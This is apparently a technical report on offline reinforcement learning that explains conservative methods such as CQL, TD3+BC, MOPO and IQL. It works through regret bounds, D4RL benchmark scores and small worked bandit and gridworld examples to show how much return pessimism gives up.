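# The Performance Cost of Conservatism in Offline Reinforcement Learning

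## What conservative offline reinforcement learning does and how its cost is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards they bring. Usually it learns online, by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the program must learn a decision rule from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, with no further interaction during training. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the usual reason for accepting this restriction. In clinical trials, recommendation and online education, the environment includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately, and an online learner's early mistakes would affect real patients or students.

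Most offline RL methods are conservative, meaning they penalise or avoid actions the data does not support. This guards against a particular kind of error, but it also gives up reward whenever an avoided action was good.

### States, actions and a fixed dataset

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The quality of a policy is its expected return, the sum of its rewards, where a discount factor $\gamma$ (a little below 1) shrinks the later ones:

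$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, $Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma Q^\pi(s',a')]$, with $a'$ drawn from $\pi$. Algorithms use this equation to "back up" values. They discount the current estimate at the next state, add the reward, and move $Q(s,a)$ towards the result.

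An offline dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a list of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. The policy or mixture of policies that produced them is called the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. The simplest way to use the dataset is behaviour cloning (BC), which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. Doing better than BC requires coverage, which means that the dataset contains enough of the relevant states and actions. The simplest condition that Jiang and Xie use requires the behaviour policy to give nonzero probability to every action that the policy under evaluation would take.

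### How a single backup produces overestimation

To find a better policy than the one in the data, Q-learning puts a maximum into the backup. The target for $Q(s,a)$ becomes

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers all actions available in $s'$, including out-of-distribution actions, which the dataset rarely or never contains in that state. A neural network still outputs a number for those actions, but little or no data constrains it.

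Suppose the reward is $r=1$, the discount factor is $\gamma=0.99$, and the next state has three actions. Two appear in the dataset, and the network correctly values them at 10 and 8. The third does not appear, and the network extrapolates its value to 15 when the true value is 2. The correct target is $1+0.99\times10=10.9$, but the backup computes $1+0.99\times15=15.85$. This adds an error of 4.95 to the value of a state and action that are in the dataset, and the next backup carries it one step further back.

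Overestimation can occur even when the network's errors average zero. Suppose ten unsupported actions are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimated values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The maximum picks the action with the largest error, which averages about 1.5.

The result is value overestimation, meaning that the predicted return exceeds what the policy earns. An online learner would try the third action, receive 2 instead of 15 and correct the estimate. An offline learner cannot make this correction, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes how the errors compound during training, sometimes to complete collapse. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) ran soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, with no offline safeguard on recordings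 of a half-trained simulated runner. The resulting policy earned less than random actions do, while plain imitation of the same recordings did far better.

### Four ways to be cautious

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the value estimates. Kumar and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary temporal-difference error, which is the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and its backup target. In the most common variant the loss is

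$$\min_Q\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q-\hat{\mathcal{B}}\hat Q\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy as estimated from the data and $\hat{\mathcal{B}}\hat Q$ is the backup target. The log-sum-exp term is a soft maximum, dominated by the highest value at each state. In the three-action example it comes to about 15.01. If the dataset contains its two actions equally often, the second term is their mean, 9, so the penalty is about 6 times $\alpha$. Minimising it pushes the unseen action's value down and the two recorded actions' values up.

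Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as the dataset grows, so an $\alpha$ that suits a small dataset is more conservative than the guarantee requires on a large one.

TD3+BC leaves the value loss alone and constrains the policy. It builds on TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm, in which a critic network estimates $Q$ and an actor network outputs the action. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added one imitation term to the actor's objective:

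$$\pi=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\frac1N\sum_i|Q(s_i,a_i)|}$$

The first term favours actions to which the critic assigns high values, and the second pulls the policy towards the recorded action. Dividing by the mean absolute $Q$ keeps the balance between them from depending on the scale of the task's rewards. The default is $\alpha=2.5$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the method as a simple and strong baseline.

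An uncertainty penalty takes its deduction from the reward. In MOPO, the method of Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, an ensemble of neural networks first learns to predict the environment's next state and reward from the dataset. The policy then trains inside this learned simulator on a reduced reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the largest predicted spread among the ensemble's members. An unfamiliar action costs little if every member makes a confident prediction about it, so the policy can leave the data on purpose. Yu and colleagues tested this by taking recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and rewriting the rewards to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards, and MOPO's policy averaged 4,017. They also prove that the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one if $u$ bounds the model's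 error. The ensemble spread they use in practice is a heuristic without that guarantee, which leaves $\lambda$ to be tuned by hand. The approach is still in use: *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of it to real robots.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by never asking for the value of an unrecorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a separate state-value function $V(s)$, which they fit to the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared loss:

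$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The backup target is then $r+\gamma V(s')$. At $\tau=0.5$ the loss is symmetric and $V$ is the average over recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau$ as the degree of optimism within the data. If the two recorded actions are worth 10 and 8 and are equally common, $V=8+2\tau$, which does not depend on the spurious 15 and equals 9 at $\tau=0.5$, 9.4 at $\tau=0.7$, and 9.8 at $\tau=0.9$.

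Kostrikov and colleagues get a policy from these values by imitating the recorded actions with weights $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$, so better-than-average actions count for more. With a small $\beta$, the weights are nearly equal and the policy is close to behaviour cloning.

If the third action in the example were really worth 15, the dataset would look exactly the same. CQL would still push the action's estimated value down, TD3+BC would still pull the policy towards the other two actions, and IQL's backup would still leave it out. An uncertainty penalty would also make the action less attractive, unless the learned models happened to make similar predictions about it. Conservatism reduces performance in cases like this one, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from cases where caution is right.

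How cautious a method is depends on its penalty strength. The notation is easy to misread because increasing the same Greek letter makes one of the two best-known methods more cautious and the other less.

| Method | Setting | More caution when the setting is |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | $\alpha$, weight on the value penalty | larger |
| TD3+BC | $\alpha$, weight on $Q$ in the policy objective | smaller |
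| Uncertainty penalty | $\lambda$, weight on estimated ignorance | larger |
| IQL | $\tau$ and $\beta$ | smaller |

The meaning of $\alpha$ in TD3+BC also varies between papers. *Improving TD3-BC* puts $\alpha$ in front of the imitation term, so a larger $\alpha$ means more caution. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps Fujimoto and Gu's original convention, under which $\alpha=0$ is plain behaviour cloning. It reports better results at 0.2 than at the default 2.5, so more imitation helped on its tasks. From here on, this report uses Fujimoto and Gu's convention for $\alpha$ in TD3+BC.

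### Normalized scores and the D4RL datasets

The standard benchmark is D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020 as a set of fixed datasets, each with a simulator for testing the trained policy. Its datasets cover mazes, a robotic hand, a kitchen and driving, but the most often reported results come from three simulated walking or running robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. *Minari* (2026), a public dataset library, now hosts 31 D4RL datasets and 26 newer ones for the same kind of continuous control.

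Raw returns on these robots differ by thousands, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

$$\text{normalized score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to the average return of uniformly random actions. For the three robots, 100 corresponds to the return of an SAC agent trained online. On HalfCheetah, the expert return is 12,135, and the published tables imply a random return of about −280. CQL achieved a return of 5,232 after training on the medium dataset, which gives a normalised score of $100\times(5{,}232+280)/(12{,}135+280)=44.4$. One point on this robot equals about 124 units of return. Behaviour cloning scored 36.1 on the same data, so CQL's lead of 8.3 points is a little over 1,000 units.

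Scores can exceed 100 because the reference expert is one good agent, not the best possible policy. CQL, for example, reached 111.0 on one of the Walker2d datasets.

Each robot has several datasets, which differ in data quality, that is, in how high the recorded returns are:

- Random data comes from a policy with random initial weights.
- Medium-replay data is everything an SAC agent recorded while it trained up to a middling level, early failures included.
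- Medium data comes from one such half-trained agent, run for a million steps.
- Medium-expert data mixes equal amounts of expert and weaker data, two million steps in all.
- Expert data comes from a fully trained agent.

Behaviour cloning scores show roughly how far apart the tiers are. On HalfCheetah, Fujimoto and Gu measured 2.0, 34.7, 36.6, 67.6 and 105.2, in the order of the list. The tiers also differ in size and variety. The medium-replay sets hold only about 100,000 to 200,000 steps and record many policies, while the medium sets record one. A difference in scores between those two tiers could therefore come from the quality, variety or quantity of the data.

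### What "cost" is a cost against

The cost of conservatism is the return lost because of the penalty or constraint, measured against a baseline. Papers use four different baselines and call each result the cost of conservatism, although each measures something different.

The cleanest experiment varies only the penalty and keeps the rest of the method fixed. Fujimoto and Gu did this for TD3+BC. They found effectively no difference between $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=3$, but performance fell on some datasets at $\alpha=1$, which is closer to imitation, and on some at $\alpha=4$, which is closer to unconstrained RL. Since nothing else changes, any gap between a given setting and the best one is due to the penalty. But this measures only the performance lost by choosing a bad setting. The best setting may still be quite conservative, and the comparison can't show how much performance is lost as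 a result. Finding the best setting also requires trial runs in the real environment (oracle tuning), which offline RL is supposed to avoid.

Comparing with a less conservative method can reveal some of that hidden loss. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO alongside MBPO, which is nearly the same algorithm without the uncertainty penalty. MOPO scored far higher on HalfCheetah medium-expert data (63.3 against 9.7) but lower on Hopper medium-expert data (23.7 against 56.0). The spread across the six training runs was as wide as 38 points, so the exact differences are not very reliable. Removing the penalty recovered some return on Hopper, but MBPO still scored only half as much as behaviour cloning, which copies the data and scored 111.9.

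Most pairs of methods are less well matched than MOPO and MBPO. When Fujimoto and Gu removed CQL's implementation adjustments, such as changes to the network architecture and a pre-training phase, its scores dropped sharply on many datasets. A performance gap between two published methods can therefore come mostly from such details rather than from conservatism.

People usually take "cost" to mean the distance to the optimal policy, which has to be measured on a problem with a known answer. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a problem. The policy makes a single decision, the action is a point in the plane, and the reward is minus its squared distance from the origin, so the best action is the origin. The 10,000 recorded actions scatter around (2, 2) with unit variance in each direction, and TD3+BC's imitation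 term keeps the policy away from the origin.

Suppose the critic is exactly right. The mean absolute $Q$ over the data is 10, so the default $\alpha=2.5$ gives $\lambda=0.25$, and the objective peaks at the action (1.6, 1.6), which earns −5.12. The optimum earns 0 and the behaviour policy averages −10, so the learned policy loses 5.12 relative to the optimum but gains 4.88 relative to the behaviour policy.

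In this toy problem, the imitation term causes the entire shortfall because the critic is perfect. With a real dataset, part of the gap to the optimum comes from missing information, which no method could recover, however little conservatism it used. The optimum is the natural baseline in theoretical work, which uses it in bounds on suboptimality. For the D4RL robot tasks, the optimum is unknown, and the reference score of 100 is a poor substitute.

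The behaviour policy is the most practically meaningful baseline, since it is often whatever the hospital or factory does today. A conservative method that only matches it has learned nothing useful from the rewards. Beating it doesn't show that conservatism sacrificed little performance, as the toy problem demonstrates. Papers also often report behaviour cloning in place of the behaviour policy, and a clone can perform much worse than the policy it copies. On Walker2d medium-expert data, where half the steps come from an expert, Fu and colleagues measured 6.4 points for behaviour cloning and 111.0 for CQL, but some of that gap comes from the clone's failure to reproduce the behaviour policy.

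## What theory says about the return given up

Theorists call a learned policy's shortfall from the optimum its suboptimality or regret, and they usually say "pessimism" where practitioners say "conservatism". Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derived a two-term bound on regret in which pessimism raises one term and lowers the other.

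### Why overestimates do more harm than underestimates

The bound applies to any decision that picks the option with the highest estimated value. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its estimate. Let $x^*$ be the option that is really best and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\inf_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big)+\sup_x\Big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\Big).$$

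Here inf and sup are the smallest and largest values over all options. In offline RL, the options are policies, $f$ is the expected return $J$, and $\hat f$ is whatever the algorithm computes from the dataset.

The proof uses three differences that sum to the loss on the left for any option $x$: $f(x^*)-\hat f(x)$, $\hat f(x)-\hat f(\hat x)$ and $\hat f(\hat x)-f(\hat x)$. The second is never positive, because $\hat x$ has the highest estimate. The third is the overestimate of a single option, so it is at most the largest overestimate of any option. The loss is therefore at most the first difference plus the largest overestimate for every $x$, including the one that makes the first difference smallest.

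The infimum is small as long as the value of one good policy is not greatly underestimated. Keeping the supremum small is far harder when there are many policies, because it requires that no policy's value be greatly overestimated.

Buckman and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit, a problem with a single state in which each action, or arm, pays a random reward. The first of 1,000 arms pays 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others pays 1 with probability 0.01. The dataset holds 10,000 pulls of the first arm and one pull of each other arm. At least one of those 999 single pulls almost certainly paid 1, which gives that arm a perfect average, while the first arm's average is about 0.99. A greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest average, therefore chooses a bad arm and loses 0.98 in expected reward, even though the data covers the best arm well.

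They argue that real problems usually resemble this one because bad policies are plentiful, good ones are rare, and there are far more policies than data. A greedy algorithm will therefore probably overestimate some policy badly, and that policy will probably be poor. The theorem doesn't depend on this claim about real problems.

The bound also shows that low estimates do not by themselves reduce the return. If an algorithm subtracts the same constant from every policy's estimate, the supremum falls by that constant, the infimum rises by it, and the algorithm still picks the same policy. A penalty changes which policy the algorithm picks only if it is larger for some policies than for others.

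### What an uncertainty penalty does to the bound

In what Buckman and colleagues call an uncertainty-aware algorithm, each backup subtracts $\alpha$ times a measure of how poorly the data determines the result. Their $\alpha$ runs from 0 (greedy) to 1 (fully pessimistic). Let $\mu^\pi$ be a high-probability limit on the error in policy $\pi$'s estimated return before any penalty. The penalty lowers that estimate by $\alpha\mu^\pi$, so it can now be too low by as much as $(1+\alpha)\mu^\pi$ but too high by only $(1-\alpha)\mu^\pi$. Putting these limits into the general bound gives

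$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\inf_\pi\Big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)+(1+\alpha)\,\mu^\pi\Big)+(1-\alpha)\,\sup_\pi\mu^\pi.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the supremum disappears, and with it the need for data about every policy. In exchange, uncertainty about good policies counts double.

A bandit with two arms shows how penalising uncertainty can lose return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Arm A has 10,000 samples with an average of 0.6, and arm B has 16 samples with an average of 0.8. Suppose both averages equal the true means, so B is better by 0.2. The algorithm subtracts a penalty of $\alpha/\sqrt n$ from each arm's average, where $n$ is the arm's number of samples, and picks the arm with the higher result. At $\alpha=1$, A's penalised value is $0.6-0.01=0.59$ and B's is $0.8-0.25=0.55$, so the algorithm picks A and loses 0.2 in expected reward.

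The bound is lower at $\alpha=1$ than at $\alpha=0$, but the actual loss is higher. At $\alpha=0$ the greedy rule picks B and loses nothing, while the bound is 0.46. At $\alpha=1$ the fully pessimistic rule loses 0.2, and the bound is 0.22.

Less pessimism never lowers this bound. Raising $\alpha$ shifts weight from the largest uncertainty of any policy to the uncertainty of one policy, so the total cannot rise. Buckman and colleagues nevertheless say that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the extremes. That is plausible for the return a policy earns, but it doesn't follow from minimising the bound. In the two-arm bandit, the algorithm picks B whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.83. In the 1,000-arm bandit, with the same form of penalty, an $\alpha$ just above 0.01 is enough to pick the first arm. Any $\alpha$ between those two values loses no return in either problem.

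More data also removes the loss. At $\alpha=1$, B needs a penalty below 0.21 to beat A's 0.59, which takes 23 samples of B. A designer who wants more certainty needs more samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true mean, implies that an interval of $\pm1/\sqrt n$ contains an arm's true mean with at least 73% probability. Raising that to 99% requires a penalty of about $1.63/\sqrt n$, and the algorithm then needs 57 samples of B before it picks the better arm.

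### Penalties that shrink with data and penalties that do not

Buckman and colleagues contrast this with proximal algorithms, which penalise a policy's distance from the behaviour policy as it appears in the data. Their version measures distance by total variation, the amount of probability one would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. It subtracts

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\hat\pi_\beta)$$

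at each state, and the sample size appears nowhere in the formula.

In the two-arm bandit, let $w$ be the whole weight on the total variation. The behaviour policy picked A in 99.84% of the samples. Moving a probability of 0.1 from A to B raises the expected reward by $0.1\times0.2$ and adds $0.1\times w$ to the penalty. If $w$ is above 0.2, no move is worthwhile and the learned policy reproduces the data's proportions. Its expected reward is 0.6003, about 0.2 short of the best. Because the fixed penalty does not depend on the amount of data, multiplying the dataset by 1,000 leaves this result unchanged, whereas the $1/\sqrt n$ penalty on B falls to about 0.008. If $w$ is below 0.2, the algorithm moves all its probability to B, even if B's average came from a single lucky sample.

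With more actions, the result can fall between imitation and the optimum. Buckman and colleagues give the exact solution for one state. Every action whose value is within $w$ of the best keeps its probability from the data, and the remaining probability goes to the best action. Suppose three actions are worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the data contains them in proportions of 10%, 60% and 30%. With $w=0.2$, the policy drops the worst action and chooses the best 40% of the time and the second-best 60%. Its expected return is 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the behaviour policy and 0.80 for the best action. The policy gives up 0.06 however much data there is, because the 0.7 action keeps its 60% share.

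For this reason, Buckman and colleagues say that a proximal algorithm need not reach the optimal policy even with infinite data, and that it is identical to imitation once $\alpha\ge1-\gamma$. When each reward is at most 1, a discounted return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a small probability $\delta$ to a better action gains at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty for the move is $\alpha\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is at least as large as that maximum gain whenever $\alpha\ge1-\gamma$. At the common discount factor of 0.99, the algorithm is therefore pure imitation for every $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1.

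The uncertainty penalty becomes the proximal one if every action's uncertainty is set to its largest possible value. An action sampled ten thousand times is then treated as no more certain than one never sampled. Buckman and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-aware algorithms are strictly better than proximal ones, and their small gridworld experiments support this. They also describe a dataset that mixes a few expert demonstrations with many random actions. Imitation gets worse as the random data accumulates, but the uncertainty-aware algorithm still follows the expert, because extra data elsewhere doesn't make the expert's actions less certain.

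In 2020, Buckman and colleagues placed CQL in the proximal family and MOPO in the uncertainty-aware one. TD3+BC, from 2021, is also proximal, because its imitation term has a fixed weight. Buckman and colleagues expected uncertainty-aware methods to make the proximal family obsolete once researchers learned to measure uncertainty in neural networks. That measurement is still the obstacle, and Jiang and Xie wrote in 2025 that reliable uncertainty estimates for individual states and actions are hard to obtain beyond simple linear models. A common substitute applies the linear formula to the last layer of a network, but this breaks the theoretical guarantee.

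Buckman and colleagues argue against trying to improve a fixed penalty by tuning $\alpha$ or by reducing it as the dataset grows. Tuning requires tests in the real environment. A principled schedule for reducing $\alpha$ would have to be based on an estimate of uncertainty, and the algorithm might as well use that estimate directly.

Distance from the behaviour policy is also a poor measure of what the data can support over many steps. Jiang and Xie consider an environment with one state and two actions, and a behaviour policy that picks between them at random. A policy that always picks the first action doubles that action's probability at each step, so over 20 steps its sequence of actions is about a million times as likely as under the behaviour policy. But half the dataset consists of that action in that state, so a moderate amount of data is enough to evaluate the policy accurately.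 A rule that keeps whole sequences of actions close to the data would exclude this policy unnecessarily.

Jiang and Xie also see the opposite fault in the Kullback–Leibler penalty, a common distance penalty based on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Because the logarithm grows slowly, making an action 1,000 times as likely as it was in the data adds only 6.9 to the penalty each time the policy takes that action. A distance penalty can therefore block a well-supported change to the policy while allowing an unsupported one.

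### What pessimism guarantees

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved the best-known positive result in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last of a task's $H$ steps. At each step, it estimates the backed-up value of every state and action from the data, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and clips the result to the range of possible returns. It then chooses the action with the highest resulting value.

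The penalty has to satisfy one condition. With high probability, $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ must be at least as large as the error in the estimated backup, at every state, action and step. Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The factor of 2 arises because an estimate may already be too low by $\Gamma_h$ before the algorithm subtracts $\Gamma_h$ again. The expectation covers only the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. In the 1,000-arm bandit, the bound therefore depends on the 10,000 pulls of the good arm and not on the 999 bad arms.

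Jin and colleagues trace the greedy rule's failure to what they call spurious correlation. The algorithm chooses its policy with the same data that produced the errors in its estimates, so it tends to choose a policy whose value it overestimates. A large enough penalty removes this source of regret. The remaining regret, called intrinsic uncertainty, comes from having too little data about the optimal policy, and no algorithm can eliminate it.

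Jin and colleagues derive a concrete penalty for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ counts how often that pair occurs in the data at that step. When $K$ recorded episodes cover the optimal policy's path well, regret is at most of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many episodes. They also prove the algorithm minimax optimal up to factors of $d$ and $H$, meaning that no other algorithm's worst case is better by more than such factors, which can be large in a long task with many features.

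Jiang and Xie extend the comparison to policies other than the optimal one. Let $C_\pi$ be the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often policy $\pi$ visits the pair to how often it appears in the data. Without pessimism, the regret bound grows with the square root of the largest $C_\pi$ among the candidate policies. If a task branches into two new states at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible paths, and the largest $C_\pi$ is at least a million for any dataset. With pessimism, the bound involves only the $C_\pi$ of the policy chosen for comparison. The learned policy is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data covers well, even if the data doesn't cover the optimal policy well.

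The guarantee is strongest when the data comes from a near-expert, because the best actions are then the most frequent. Suppose the better of two arms accounts for 9,000 of 10,000 samples. A penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ on that arm is 0.0105, so a pessimistic rule loses at most 0.021 if the true means lie inside their intervals. If the arms' means differ by 0.5, a policy that copies the data's proportions loses a tenth of that, or 0.05. Four times as much data in the same proportions would halve the limit on the pessimistic rule's loss but leave the copying policy's loss unchanged.

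### Whether other rules do as well

More than one rule can be minimax optimal. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) studies bandits in which the dataset contains $n_i$ samples of arm $i$. It proves that no rule can guarantee a regret smaller than order $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$, which depends on the least-sampled arm. It also shows that both pessimistic and optimistic rules reach this limit if they adjust each arm's average reward by a suitable amount.

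A short calculation, which also covers the greedy rule, shows why. Suppose each arm has an interval that extends a certain width above and below its average, and every arm's true mean lies inside its interval.

| Rule | Picks the arm with the highest | Loses at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | average minus width | twice the best arm's width |
| Greedy | average | the best arm's width plus the chosen arm's width |
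| Optimistic | average plus width | twice the chosen arm's width |

None of the three rules can lose more than twice the largest width in the dataset, which is about $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$, up to a factor that grows slowly with the number of arms. The rules are equally good by this worst-case measure, because either the best arm or the chosen arm can be the one with the least data.

Pessimism fails when the 1,000-arm bandit is reversed, so that the first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.99, while the sample counts stay the same. A rule with a $1/\sqrt n$ penalty values the first arm at about 0.49 and every other arm at 0 or below. It therefore picks the first arm and loses 0.49 in expected reward, while the greedy rule picks an arm that gave a reward of 1 and loses nothing. Because the sample counts are the same in both versions, they can't be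 used to choose between the rules, and choosing pessimism means assuming that rarely tried actions are mostly bad.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* does identify a standard that favours pessimism. This standard weights each problem by how hard it is to estimate the value of the best policy, so a rule is penalised less for failing where the data contain little information about the best arm. Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, conclude from the unweighted result that pessimism "may not necessarily play a special role" in offline optimisation.

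Their own theorem supports a narrower case for it. In their setting, the learner picks an action in each of $n$ rounds but sees only the reward of the action that a fixed behaviour policy chose. An adversary sets the rewards. The usual estimator divides each observed reward by the probability of the behaviour policy picking that action. Gabbianelli and colleagues add a small constant to the divisor, which biases the estimates downwards, most of all for rare actions. If the constant is 0.01, the estimate for an action that the behaviour policy picks 1% of the time is on average half the true value.

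This algorithm's regret against a comparison policy $\pi$ is at most of order $\sqrt{nC}$ when the constant is tuned to $\pi$, where $C=\sum_a\pi(a)/\pi_\beta(a)$, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the number of actions. The standard analysis of Exp3, the same algorithm without the constant, gives a bound of order $\sqrt{n/\min_a\pi_\beta(a)}$ against every policy. Suppose the comparison policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes half the time, and the behaviour policy takes its rarest action with probability 1 in 1,000. Then $C$ is 2, $1/\min_a\pi_\beta(a)$ is 1,000, and the pessimistic bound is about 22 times smaller. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that Exp3 does that much worse. Gabbianelli and colleagues say that their results do not settle the debate, but that pessimism remains effective for guarantees against well-covered policies.

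Averaging over problems favours a different policy from judging by the worst one. *Bayesian* suboptimality is regret averaged over a prior distribution, which states how likely each possible problem was before the data arrived. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that this average is lowest for a greedy policy, which in each situation picks the action with the highest expected reward given the prior and the data. No other policy, including a pessimistic one, can therefore do better on average.

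The prior lowers the estimates for rarely tried arms, much as a penalty would. In the original 1,000-arm bandit, suppose the prior for each arm has a mean of 0.01 and carries as much weight as 100 pulls. After one successful pull, an arm's expected reward is only $2/101$, or about 0.02, while the first arm's is about 0.98. The Bayesian greedy rule picks the right arm without a penalty, but only because the prior implies that most arms are bad. If the prior is wrong, the result can no longer be used to predict how the rule will perform.

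### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Pessimistic methods usually maximise worst-case return. They choose the policy whose return is highest in its least favourable environment among those compatible with the data. One could instead minimise worst-case regret, the largest possible gap in return to the best policy. In a single known environment, the two aims are the same, because regret is the best achievable return, which is fixed, minus the policy's return. Jiang and Xie point out that the aims differ when the environment is uncertain, because the best achievable return then varies from one possible environment to the next.

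The two-arm bandit shows the difference. With intervals of $\pm1/\sqrt n$ and rewards of at most 1, A's true mean lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and B's between 0.55 and 1.

| Choice | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.61 − 0.55 = 0.06 |

Maximising worst-case return selects A, and minimising worst-case regret selects B. Worst-case return ignores how good B might be, whereas regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss, which is closer to what people mean by the cost of conservatism.

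Randomising can reduce worst-case regret further. In Jiang and Xie's example, two arms have the same worst-case regret, and choosing between them at random halves it because no single environment makes both arms bad. Maximising worst-case return still means choosing one of the arms.

Minimising worst-case regret has its own drawback, since it can favour actions nobody has tried. Suppose a hospital's usual treatment has a true mean between 0.39 and 0.41, and the only alternative has no data, so its mean could be anything from 0 to 1. Keeping the usual treatment could give a regret as high as 0.61, while switching every patient to the untested one could give at most 0.41, so this criterion favours switching. Maximising worst-case return favours the usual treatment, because its mean is at least 0.39 and the untested treatment's could be 0.

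## Small problems where the best policy is known

The bounds in the previous section are upper limits, so a method may lose far less than they allow. Three studies estimate the actual loss more closely by using problems with exact or nearly exact solutions.

### A gridworld and four small games

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues tested their theory on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right, but with probability 0.2 it slips in a random direction. Each combination of square and move gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability, about 0.75 on average, and otherwise gives no reward. There are only 256 combinations, so ordinary dynamic programming finds the best policy.

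They compared imitation, a naive algorithm with no penalty, and an algorithm from each of the two pessimistic families in their theory, one using an uncertainty penalty and the other a proximal penalty.

In one experiment the dataset held 2,000 steps, and the behaviour policy ranged from uniformly random to optimal. In the other, the behaviour policy acted at random half the time and optimally the other half, while the dataset grew from a single step to 200,000. Each result is an average over 1,000 trials.

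The naive algorithm did well on random data and badly on data from a near-optimal policy. An optimal policy that always makes the same move in a given square leaves at least 192 of the 256 combinations of square and move unrecorded. The implementation gave each unrecorded combination a random reward estimate between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of a square's three untried moves gets an estimate above 0.9 is 27%, so an untried move will look excellent in about 17 of the 64 squares.

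Imitation showed the opposite pattern, because its performance matches that of the policy it copies. A half-random behaviour policy makes the best move 62.5% of the time, and imitation settles at that rate however much data it has.

The uncertainty penalty gave the best results overall, and its policy approached the optimum as the dataset grew. The proximal penalty improved on imitation but did not reach the optimum, as the theory predicts. Its weight was 1, so the policy chooses any move whose value is within 1 of the best as often as that move appears in the data. The reward for a single step is at most 1, so the policy probably still makes many mildly wrong moves. Buckman and colleagues chose both penalty weights by manual search, so the comparison includes some oracle tuning.

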